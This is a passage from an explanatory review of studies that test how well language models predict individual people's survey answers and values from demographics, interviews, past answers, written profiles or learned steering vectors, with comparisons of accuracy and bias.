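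These exaggerations matter to a company or campaign that uses simulated people to decide whom to target. Chen and colleagues compared which group most favored each answer and found that Sonnet's single answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS ones. Many of those mistakes would matter little, because the real groups hardly differed. Predicting a large division where there is little or none is more serious. In 28% of the WVS comparisons, real groups differed by 10 points or less but Sonnet's predictions differed by 25 or more. For example, on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, groups with different education levels differed by under 5 points, but Sonnet predicted a 74-point gap.

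### Limits of the comparison

The study gave the models only demographic facts, so it can't show how well they would reason from a person's own opinions, such as those given in an interview. Park and colleagues found that using interviews reduced stereotyping.

The baselines also had an advantage over the models because they used people's answers to the same questions that the models had to predict. These answers came from half of a pool of 14,704 GSS and 91,774 WVS respondents. The lookups in IndieValueCatalog had the same advantage over GPT-4o.

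With about 100 people per question, the accuracy on any single question is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. The overall scores are less uncertain because they combine 10 or 16 questions, but they depend on the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' GSS predictions, compared with 1% to 3% when Chen and colleagues reran the same prompt.

Huang and Lee tested different models and questions, and their results support the main finding. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six facts about each person, including party and religion, and gave the same facts to an *ordered logit*, a form of regression for answers that have an order. The language models agreed with people's answers less well than the regression did in four of six comparisons and tied with it in the other two.

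The models made different mistakes. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude predicted that 34% would. Its average error on a five-point scale was 1.62 steps for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. All three models nearly always predicted that a person would either agree or disagree, although 26% of the respondents had chosen "neither agree nor disagree".

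### Predicting a country

Some of the more encouraging results come from *country-conditioned prompting*, in which researchers name a country in the prompt and compare the model's answers with that country's survey results. Wedgwood and colleagues tried it with personalization, personas and forecasting.

Three of the four models matched a country's survey results best when asked to forecast how someone from that country would answer. This reduced the average distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the survey results from 0.343 to 0.270, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model where the user came from reduced it only to 0.336. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by about 0.02 regardless of the prompt. The gains were largest on religion and for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, where opinion differs most from the models' default answers. They were much smaller for Britain, Canada and the United States,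 and on questions about trust in institutions.

This success doesn't carry over to individuals. Wedgwood and colleagues compare a single model answer with a whole country's distribution. If 60% of a country says yes, the closest single answer is "yes", which still leaves a distance of 0.4. The model scores best by giving the country's typical answer, and it would give the same answer for every citizen. Success therefore shows at most that the model can match a majority baseline for the country. Wedgwood and colleagues say that their test concerns aggregates and not any individual's beliefs.

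*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) came closer to simulating individuals. It used a model to write 93,312 profiles of fictional people, one for every combination of settings on ten cultural traits, and found that the profiles' answers broadly followed those of real demographic groups. But because the people are fictional, there are no real person's answers to check each prediction against.

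A country average can also be the wrong target. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* measured how individualist three models' advice was on dilemmas such as arranged marriage. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey results for the user's country, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which the study attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japanese people as group-minded. Closing these gaps would fit the advice to each country's average respondent, which might make it worse for a Nigerian woman who wants to refuse an arranged marriage.

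Country also predicts values less well than people often assume. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, including WVS answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and they reject strong claims that culture determines values. Of the values they studied, only conformity seemed suitable for measuring a shared culture.

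### The case for demographics

Party strongly predicts political views, even though demographics seem to predict almost nothing in Desmet and Wacziarg's figures, which average over every kind of question. Pew Research Center's *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* (2019) reports a survey of 9,895 American adults. Across 30 political values, Republicans and Democrats differed by 39 percentage points on average. The gap was 17 points between white and nonwhite adults, 10 by education or age, and 6 between men and women.

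A small η² can also hide a useful gain in accuracy. Take a yes/no question on which half of all people say yes, and two equally large groups whose shares of yes answers differ by *d*. Each group's share lies d/2 from the overall half, so the variation between groups is (d/2)². The total variation is 1/4, and dividing gives

η² = d²

Predicting each group's more common answer gives an accuracy of 50% plus half the gap between the groups. With a 39-point gap, group membership explains only 15% of the variation in answers, but using it raises accuracy from 50% to 69.5%. With a 6-point gap, it explains 0.4% and raises accuracy to 53%. The 1.4% that party explains in the GSS corresponds to a gap of about 12 points. This gap is smaller than Pew's partly because the GSS asks about much more than politics, and partly because party divisions have grown since the 1970s.

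When a model knows nothing else about someone, a few facts can help a good deal, as they did for GPT-4o on IndieValueCatalog. Which facts to give depends on the question. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) gave models five facts about each respondent from the rest of the survey, including opinions as well as demographics. This brought the predicted totals closer to the real ones, most of all on contested questions. Facts that correlated with the answer in survey data worked better than facts the models chose. The study scored only totals, so it doesn't show whether the models predicted each person's answers correctly.

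The strongest argument for using demographics to predict values relies on party affiliation, which is hardly a demographic trait. Desmet and Wacziarg point out that people can choose a party that suits their opinions but generally can't choose their gender that way. A woman therefore reveals much more about her values to a model by saying she is a Republican than by saying she is 52.

Even people in the same party can differ widely. In Pew's survey, 89% of white Democrats but only 44% of black Democrats said that a person can be moral without believing in God. Adding race to the prompt would help with this question, but a model that gave every black Democrat the group's majority answer would still be wrong about 44% of them.

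Cronbach's rule from the 1950s, that guesses should vary less when the evidence is weaker, gives a way to decide how much weight to put on demographics. The correlation between people's answers and their group averages is the square root of η². For confidence in banks, η² is 0.015, so the correlation is 0.12, and predictions based on politics should vary only 12% as much as people's real answers. In Pew's survey, 86% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted stricter gun laws, which gives a correlation of about 0.56 if the two parties are equally large. A model that used party well would therefore predict very different answers for Democrats and Republicans about guns, but almost the same answers about banks.

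## How well do models predict people they have detailed information about?

Two research teams gave models much more information about each person than a few demographic facts, and their results appear to conflict. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to raise a model's accuracy on General Social Survey (GSS) questions from about 60% to 73%. When Peng and colleagues gave a model more than 500 answers from each person, it predicted that person's answers in new studies hardly any better than it did from 14 demographic facts.

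### Interviewing a thousand people

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which other researchers had designed to collect life stories from across the United States. The interviewer asked first for the person's life story, then about family, work, health, politics, religion and money, and based follow-up questions on the answers. The last question was "What do you value the most in your life?" Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

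They then answered the core GSS questions and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In the November 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as the participant would, and varied the information it was given about that person. The demographic version had five facts: age, sex, race, party and political ideology. The self-description version had a short paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they might to a stranger. The survey version had the person's personality answers and all their GSS answers except the ones the model had to predict.

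Park and colleagues left out 27 GSS questions that the interview also asked, such as whether the person was married, leaving 150. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement each version closed.

| Predictor | GSS accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5, self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
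| Opus 5.5, demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5, survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Retest agreement | 79.5% | 100% |

For the average person, the majority baseline gets about 89 of the 150 questions right, and the simulation with both the interview and the survey answers gets 109. When people answer the questions again two weeks later, they match their own original answers on 119. The simulation's 20 extra correct answers over the baseline are good evidence that it distinguishes between people.

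The simulation's score falls to 70.7% when its answers are compared with what participants said two weeks later. The score from demographic facts barely changes, from 60.4% to 60.3%. Most of the benefit of detailed information therefore remains, but some of it may come from things that affected all of a person's answers in the first round, such as their mood, and not from lasting opinions.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same 150 questions, an advantage that the lookups in IndieValueCatalog also had. The model scored 69.0% before this training. A copy they trained in the same way, but with only demographic facts about each person, scored 62.2%. Other people's answers were much more useful to the model when it also had detailed information about the person whose answers it was predicting.

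The 2024 version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported 85% for simulations based on interviews. This is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when retested. On the 150 questions in the revised version, the GPT-4o interview simulations have a raw accuracy of 65.6% and a ratio of 0.83. GPT-4o has a ratio of 0.71 when given only five demographic facts, which means much of the 85% depended little on the interviews.

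Other researchers can check only part of this work. Park and colleagues share the participants' survey answers with academics on request, but they have not released the interviews, which would be hard to make anonymous. Park and two of these colleagues have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

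### Attitudes are harder than facts

The 150 questions cover much more than values. Some are about a person's circumstances, such as whether they have a supervisor at work, so Park and colleagues' results by type of question give a better idea of how well the simulations predict values.

| Type of question | Demographic facts | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
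| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness (18) | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

On facts and behaviour, simulations given both the interview and survey answers were 16 points more accurate than those given only demographic facts, which fell 20 points short of participants' agreement with their own answers on a retest. On social and moral attitudes, the gain was only 8 points of an 18-point gap. The overall figure of 72.8% therefore overstates how well the simulations predict values.

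The interviews helped most with facts and self-descriptions, partly because people often mention these when they talk about their lives. Survey answers helped more with attitudes. This isn't surprising, since one GSS answer about sex before marriage helps predict another on the same subject, which can easily go unmentioned in a two-hour conversation.

### How much of the interview the model needs

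Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers in each interview, which left the equivalent of about 24 minutes. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the model kept about three quarters of the advantage that interviews gave it over demographic facts. They also replaced each transcript with bullet points summarizing what the person had said. Accuracy was then 68.7%, which suggests that the model relied very little on how people expressed themselves.

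These results don't show that a 24-minute interview would work as well. Random deletion leaves a few answers from every part of the conversation, whereas a short interview would have to skip subjects or rush through them. The self-descriptions suggest that an account can be too short, since on average they worked no better than five demographic facts. One participant wrote about coming from a working middle-class family in New York, enjoying sports and nature, and valuing time with relatives. These details are personal, but they give a model little help with questions about the courts or the death penalty.

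### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire measures the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the model predicted someone's answers about one trait, Park and colleagues removed all of that person's other answers about the same trait from the survey information.

With demographic facts, the correlation between predicted and real scores across each person's five traits averaged 0.73. It rose to 0.83 with the interview and to 0.86 with the survey answers as well. When people retook the test themselves, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. The 0.73 is less impressive than it sounds because knowing what is typical, such as that most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, raises this kind of correlation. Predictions from demographic facts were off by an average of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to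 5, the same as giving everyone the average scores.

Detailed information did improve predictions here. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30. The interview simulations also reflected differences between people, with an average correlation of 0.56 across people for each trait, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

The economic games gave a very different result. In the trust game, for example, one player receives $3 and can send some of it to a second player, who gets triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four players each get $4 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which is doubled and then split equally.

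With choices scaled from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. The model's error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, while the participants' retest error was 0.21. The detailed information did help the model tell people apart a little better. The correlation across people rose from 0.04 to 0.11, but was still far below the retest correlation of 0.44.

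Opus 5.5 seems to have relied heavily on its default behaviour. Participants sent 68% of their money in the trust game and put 74% into the common pot in the public goods game. Opus 5.5 chose 50% in both games when it had no information about the player, and 52% and 56% respectively when it had the interview and survey answers. This information changed its choices much more in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or pursue their own gain at the other's expense. In that game, 64% of participants cooperated, compared with 98% of the demographic simulations and 70% of those with detailed information.

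The results were poor partly because the interviews contained little relevant evidence. When Park and colleagues had the model look for a basis for inferring each choice, it found one in only 5.5% of cases. They suggest that people's accounts of themselves and their values may not show how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, an interview in which a woman calls herself generous might not help a model predict whether she will share $5 with a stranger.

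### Distortions in the simulated group

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which a group of simulations can differ from the real group.

| Distortion | What the figures measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance from people's average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Too little variety | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
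| Wrong mix of answers | Earth-mover's distance, in steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Opinions too closely linked | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Opinions on a single dimension | Share of variation that one dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Too much ideology | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Exaggerated experimental effects | Size of effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
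| Hyper-rationality | Excess of choices towards those that earn the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

On the first seven measures, the interview and survey answers closed 46% to 64% of the gap between the demographic simulations and people. They did not help on the eighth. The median across all eight was 53.5%.

The exaggerated links between opinions matter most for judging one person's values. Someone who opposes gun control may well support generous welfare, but a model that overestimates how closely opinions follow ideology will tend to assume that they oppose both. It will then be wrong about the same kind of people who didn't fit the pattern in Ashby. Detailed information reduced this error but didn't eliminate it.

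Any program that makes one best guess per person will also produce some of these distortions. Park and colleagues compared the simulations with their gradient-boosted trees, which had the survey answers and demographic facts. The trees' predictions varied 85% as much as people's answers, and the best-informed simulations varied 87% as much. Compared with people's answers, the links between opinions were 1.45 times as strong in the trees' predictions, 1.74 times as strong in the best-informed simulations, and 2.83 times as strong in the demographic simulations. Making one best guess per person can therefore explain the remaining lack of variety, but not all of the excess consistency between opinions.

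Researchers who use simulations to plan a study could recruit too few participants, because the simulations exaggerated experimental effects. The interview simulations implied that 3 to 20 participants per group would be enough, but the effects in real people were smaller, and detecting them would take 21 to 145 per group. These ranges exclude one experiment in which people showed almost no effect.

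Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations merely repeated the answers the model would give anyway. For 200 participants, they ran a *generic simulation* with the same instructions but no information about the person. The demographic simulations matched the generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the real person's only 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. When their answers differed from the generic ones, they matched the person's 67% of the time.

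### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested simulations of people, which they call digital twins, on questions that had little to do with the information the model had been given about the person. Their participants came from a public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The 2,058 Americans in that dataset had each spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions over several weeks. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, including scales for empathy, anxiety and the need to feel unique. Others tested intelligence and financial knowledge, measured attitudes to risk or asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

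Toubia and colleagues had already tested simulations on answers from well-known experiments in behavioural economics. According to Peng and colleagues, accuracy was 72%, or 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. But that test didn't include a comparison with a model given only demographic facts, and the model's training data might have included descriptions of the experiments.

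For the new test, 23 researchers designed 19 studies in their own research areas, such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, fake news, luxury goods and hidden fees. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the dataset took part, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions each person had answered. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers score well.

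| What GPT-4.1 knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between giving GPT-4.1 a person's 500 answers and giving it 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the model's improvement over random answers came from its general knowledge of people. The correlation in the third row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences without any information about the participants.

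The correlations show that the 500 answers helped the model tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.197 is low, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 2% for demographic facts.

Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 while the other answers 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given detailed information, it might predict 3 and 5, which correctly shows who feels less in control but is still off by one point for each person. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real question about lack of control. Detailed information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. This would be enough to pick out the people who most need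 help, but less useful for estimating how one of them feels.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the simulations.

- The answers varied too little. Their spread was smaller than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They stayed close to demographic stereotypes. With 500 answers, the model's predictions differed from its predictions based on demographic facts by 0.132 on average, and from people's real answers by 0.252.
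- Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- The simulations leaned towards certain opinions. They trusted other people more than the participants did, for example, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- They knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge.

Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for the same five problems and found that detailed information reduced most of them. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points when the model had demographic facts to 2.7 when it had the interview and survey answers. The groups differed at least as much in how consistently people repeated their own answers on a retest, so some of the unequal accuracy may reflect that difference.

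The evidence on stereotyping was more mixed. With both kinds of information, the simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic simulation 69% of the time. With the interview alone, they agreed with the demographic simulation more often (72%) than with the person (69%). So even with a two-hour interview, the model still relied partly on the person's demographic group.

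### Why the results differ

The two teams scored their simulations differently, which explains some of the contrast. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on GSS questions, where random guessing gets 35%. Random answers scored 0.629 on Peng and colleagues' measure, so the simulations' scores had less room to differ.

But the contrast remains when the measures are more alike. Park and colleagues' estimated correlations across people for the GSS questions averaged 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions. Their method estimates the correlation between the opinions behind the answers, which usually gives higher figures than an ordinary correlation. Ordinary correlations for the older GPT-4o interview simulations were 0.75 for how often people pray, 0.56 for whether abortion should be legal for any reason, 0.37 for the death penalty and 0.24 for whether most people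 can be trusted. All four are above Peng and colleagues' average of 0.197, though the figure for trust is only slightly higher.

A difference between model generations is a weaker explanation. Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the GSS, whatever the models knew about the person. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the demographic score by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. GPT-4o gained a lot from detailed information on the GSS, while the newer GPT-4.1 gained almost no accuracy from it in the 19 studies. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. They didn't test Opus 5.5, so a later model might do better on their questions.

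In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers gave almost the same GSS accuracy, so the difference doesn't come from interviews being richer than questionnaires either. The amount of text also doesn't seem to matter much. Peng and colleagues shortened each person's information from about 128,000 characters to 13,000, and the results were very similar.

The best explanation is how closely the information relates to the questions. When Park and colleagues' model predicted a person's view on sex before marriage, its survey information included the person's view on sex between teenagers. Peng and colleagues' model, by contrast, might be given someone's scores for anxiety and empathy and have to predict whether they would share a news article. Its correlations were higher on questions about personality, which much of its information covered, and lower on political questions, for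 which it had little information beyond party and ideology.

Park and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the same model predicted the same people's GSS answers well and their choices in the games badly. Scoring the games the way Peng and colleagues score their outcomes gives 0.61 for random choices, 0.73 for demographic facts, 0.71 for detailed information and 0.79 for the participants' retest. The first three figures are close to those from the 19 studies, so Park and colleagues got much the same disappointing result when the questions were far from what people had talked about.

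Peng and colleagues also checked how well any program could predict from the 500 answers. They trained XGBoost, a program that uses small decision trees, on other participants' answers to each question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. GPT-4.1 matched XGBoost's correlation when XGBoost was trained on about 180 people, but matched its accuracy only up to about 75 people. Survey answers were much more useful for prediction on the GSS, where decision trees reached 72.6%. GPT-4.1's low correlation in the 19 studies therefore partly reflects how little information the 500 answers contained about the questions, and only partly a failure to use them.

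XGBoost's accuracy isn't a firm limit, since a better method or more participants might reveal patterns it missed. Some of the outcomes may also have been unstable, like people's choices in the economic games. But the comparison makes it unlikely that a better model alone would raise the correlations in the 19 studies to the level seen on the GSS. A chatbot that has information about a user's religion and politics may predict their view on abortion quite well but have little basis for predicting whether they would take a job abroad.

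## How should a person's values be represented for a model?

When Park and colleagues replaced each interview transcript with bullet points, their simulations lost less than one point of accuracy. A model evidently doesn't need a verbatim record of everything a person has said, so a system's designer has to choose what to keep. There are three main options.

| Representation | What a system might store about one woman |
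|---|---|
| Past answers | "I pray every day", "I don't trust strangers" and 130 others |
| Written value profile | "Devout and cautious, but thinks people should live as they like" |
| Learned vector | 0.42, −1.10, 0.07 and 29 other numbers |

The learned vector is a list of numbers that a program learns to calculate from the answers. Named scores, such as the 19 Schwartz values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculate for each person, are also numbers, but the woman could look up what each one means. The options differ in how well they predict her answers and in whether she can see and correct what the system has inferred about her.

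### Summarizing a person in words

Sorensen and colleagues use two models. The *encoder* writes a value profile from some of a person's ratings. The *decoder* uses the profile to give a probability for each possible answer to a new question. The decoder isn't given the original ratings, so it can't recover anything the profile leaves out.

They split each person's ratings at random, gave one part to the encoder and kept the rest for the decoder to predict. The encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they prompted but didn't train. The decoder was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which they trained on half of the people and tested on the other half. Leaving the encoder unchanged keeps the profiles in ordinary language. If they had trained both models together, the two might have developed a private code in which words predicted ratings without having their usual meanings.

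The system was tested on six datasets. In OpinionQA, about 10,000 Americans answered up to 77 survey questions. In DICES, 160 people judged whether 990 conversations were toxic. The others cover hate speech, moral judgments, political opinions in Britain and preferences between chatbot answers. Two are too small for firm conclusions. Another, ValuePrism, contains no real people, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person making moral judgments.

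### Usable information

To compare representations, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much each one helps the decoder. They train one decoder with the representation and another with no information about the person, then test both on ratings from new people. The *usable information* in a representation R is the drop in average log-loss:

I(R) = L(nothing) − L(R)

Suppose that the answers are yes or no, and that the decoder gives the same probability to the real answer every time.

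| What the decoder sees | Probability of the real answer | Log-loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Written profile | 65% | 0.431 | 0.262 |
| Past ratings | 70% | 0.357 | 0.336 |

The profile in this example keeps 0.262 / 0.336, or 78%, of the usable information in the ratings. A misleading profile can have a negative score. If it lowered the probability of the real answer to 40%, the log-loss would rise to 0.916 and the usable information would be −0.223.

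This measure avoids a problem with GPT-4o's results on IndieValueCatalog, where some of the benefit of a person's statements may have come from showing the model how people in general answer. Here, the decoder given no information about the person has already learned that in training, so any further gain has to come from information about the person. But the measure depends on the decoder, and a better one might be able to use information in a representation that Gemma couldn't.

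Past ratings contained the most usable information, followed by written profiles and then demographics. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographic facts usually gave no statistically significant gain. On OpinionQA, however, demographics contained more usable information than the profiles, because they included political affiliation and many of the questions were political. Profiles and demographics together generally did better than either alone.

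The quality of the profile also depends on which model writes it. When smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles instead of Gemini, the profiles still helped on three of the larger datasets but not on DICES.

### A few types of people

A profile written for one person may still describe a type of person. Sorensen and colleagues tested how far a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They had the decoder predict every answer with each of 100 of the profiles. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person was assigned the one that best predicted their known ratings. People assigned the same profile form a cluster, and a new person joins one in the same way.

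With two clusters, the shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight, they predicted about as well as individual profiles. The clusters also did better than grouping people by the most informative single demographic trait. For example, four clusters beat grouping by political ideology on OpinionQA, and two beat grouping by country on DICES.

On OpinionQA, one of the clusters consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the encoder received no demographic facts. On DICES, the two clusters differed in how easily people took offence, and this difference was largely unrelated to any demographic trait in the data.

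These results support grouping people without using demographics, but they also weaken the claim that written profiles capture individuals. If eight descriptions work as well as thousands, the individual profiles on these two datasets added little beyond a person's type. The summaries may have lost the details in the ratings that distinguish two people of the same type. On hate speech and ValuePrism, clustering kept at least 20% of the information but much less than individual profiles did, so opinions there may not fall into so few types.

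### Fourteen artificial sociologists

Wang and colleagues give the profile a fixed structure. Their system, ExpertIVS, uses 14 "expert agents", which are copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as different experts, such as a sociologist of religion or a criminologist. Each copy reads a respondent's WVS answers on its own subject and fills in a form. For religion, the form covers the strength of the person's faith, their specific beliefs, what they practise and what they think religion is for. The last copy summarizes demographic facts.

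The profile of an 18-year-old American woman records that she wants more equal incomes and more government ownership of industry, but also thinks competition is good. A label such as "left-wing" would have left out her view of competition.

Wang and colleagues first asked Gemini to fill in the questionnaire again from the finished profiles. It matched 90.8% of the original answers under their lenient scoring rule. Copying the original answers would score 100%, so the profiles lost about one answer in eleven. Gemini matched 98.9% of the answers on corruption but only 78.5% on economic values. Many economic questions ask for a position on a ten-point scale, which is hard to convey in a sentence.

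In the harder test, which hid a whole subject, the profiles scored 57.4% and first-person statements scored 52.1%. A plain list of questions and answers scored 53.0%, and an invented life story based on the answers scored 54.5%. The last two figures come from only 60 of the 480 respondents, while the 57.4% is the average for all 480, so the size of the profiles' advantage over those two methods is uncertain.

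The benefit also varied widely between countries. Compared with statements, the profiles added 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but only 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. Wang and colleagues suggest that structure helps more where people hold more conflicting values. Another possibility is that Gemini, which both wrote and read the profiles, is better at inferring how opinions fit together in Britain than in Egypt.

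Summaries did better than raw answers here, but worse in the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues. One likely reason is that Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to read each kind of input, whereas Gemini had no special training in drawing conclusions from a couple of hundred survey statements. A summary already contains some of those conclusions. The tests also differed. Small details help when predicting a rating from earlier ratings of the same kind, but a general picture may be more useful for predicting views on a subject the person hasn't mentioned.

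### Thirty-two numbers

VISTA, the method developed by Xu and colleagues, doesn't put a person's values into words at all. It works in four steps.

1. A language-processing program turns each of the person's answers into numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. A small network, the *value model*, combines these into 32 numbers that describe the person, each with a measure of uncertainty. It then adjusts the 32 numbers in 100 small steps to fit the person's answers better, with a penalty for moving too far from its first estimate.
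3. A second network converts the 32 numbers into a *steering vector*, a much longer list of numbers.
4. The system adds the steering vector to the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at its tenth layer, while the model reads the question and chooses an answer.

The value model learns to produce whichever 32 numbers best predict other answers from the same person, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. Llama is *frozen*, meaning its settings never change. The steering vectors have the same length for everyone and differ only in direction. The prompt stays short because it doesn't have to contain 130 answers.

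Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with putting the same answers in Llama's prompt. On the WVS, VISTA was right 64.9% of the time and prompting was right 62.3% of the time. On contested WVS questions, the two tied at about 55%. They also tied at about 63% on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans. For PrimeX, the model had to predict a person's opinions on medicine, science and risk from 18 answers about the world in general, such as whether it is a safe place.

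VISTA's biggest win, by 9.6 points, was on Food2D, which consists of simulated diners choosing between dishes. Each diner's taste depends only on how spicy a dish is and whether it is vegetarian. A short list of numbers can therefore describe these diners completely, which isn't true of real people.

### How much comes from the person

Xu and colleagues also replaced the person's 32 numbers with an average person's, and then with another respondent's. In a separate test, they ran the small value model without Llama. The scores on the WVS were as follows.

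| Method | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steered Llama, right person | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Steered Llama, average person | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Steered Llama, another person | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Answers in prompt, right person | 62.3% | 55.2% |
| Answers in prompt, another person | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Value model alone, right person | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Value model alone, average person | 72.7% | 58.7% |

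When the steered model was given an average person's numbers, it beat the prompt by about one point, although it had no information about the individual. Part of VISTA's advantage therefore comes from having learned how British and American respondents usually answer. Using the right person's information instead of another respondent's added about two points with either method. On contested questions, using the right person's information added more with the prompt (4.6 points) than with steering (3.6).

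Xu and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that learned numbers represent a person better than a written profile does. The written profile in their WVS test is a list of answers, not a summary, and Llama wasn't trained to use it. Jiang and colleagues raised a similar Llama model's accuracy by at least 16 points by training it to read such lists. A fair comparison would require training one model to read summaries and another to use learned numbers, with the same respondents and questions for both.

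In the table, the value model alone was right 78.9% of the time, 14 points more often than the steered Llama, despite having under a million adjustable settings. Most of that gap remains when both are given an average person's values. But knowing the person improved the value model's score by 6.2 points and the steered Llama's by 1.6, so about three quarters of the benefit was lost between the 32 numbers and Llama's answer. For predicting answers to a fixed survey, it would be better to use the value model alone. On PrimeX, the value model and the steered Llama scored about the same.

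All the steering experiments used this one small, older model. A stronger model might make better use of a list of answers in its prompt, which would reduce or reverse VISTA's advantage. Using VISTA with another model would require retraining the steering network and access to that model's internal activity, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't give to outsiders. The value model and the method for choosing questions don't depend on Llama, so those results may remain valid for longer.

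### Choosing the next question

Few users would answer 130 questions before asking a chatbot for help, so VISTA uses its uncertainty about a person to decide what to ask. After each answer, it draws 64 plausible versions of the person from its current estimate. A question is worth asking only if these versions would answer it differently and the answer would also help predict the other answers the system needs.

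Suppose the system is predicting whether a man approves of divorce, and currently gives this a probability of 50%. If he says that religion is important to him, the probability falls to 20%, and if he says it isn't, the probability rises to 80%. His answer would reduce the expected log-loss from 0.693 to 0.500, a gain of 0.193. A question about science that would move the probability only to 45% or 55% has an expected gain of 0.005, so the system should ask about religion. Once he has said that he prays every day, however, asking whether he believes in God would add very little.

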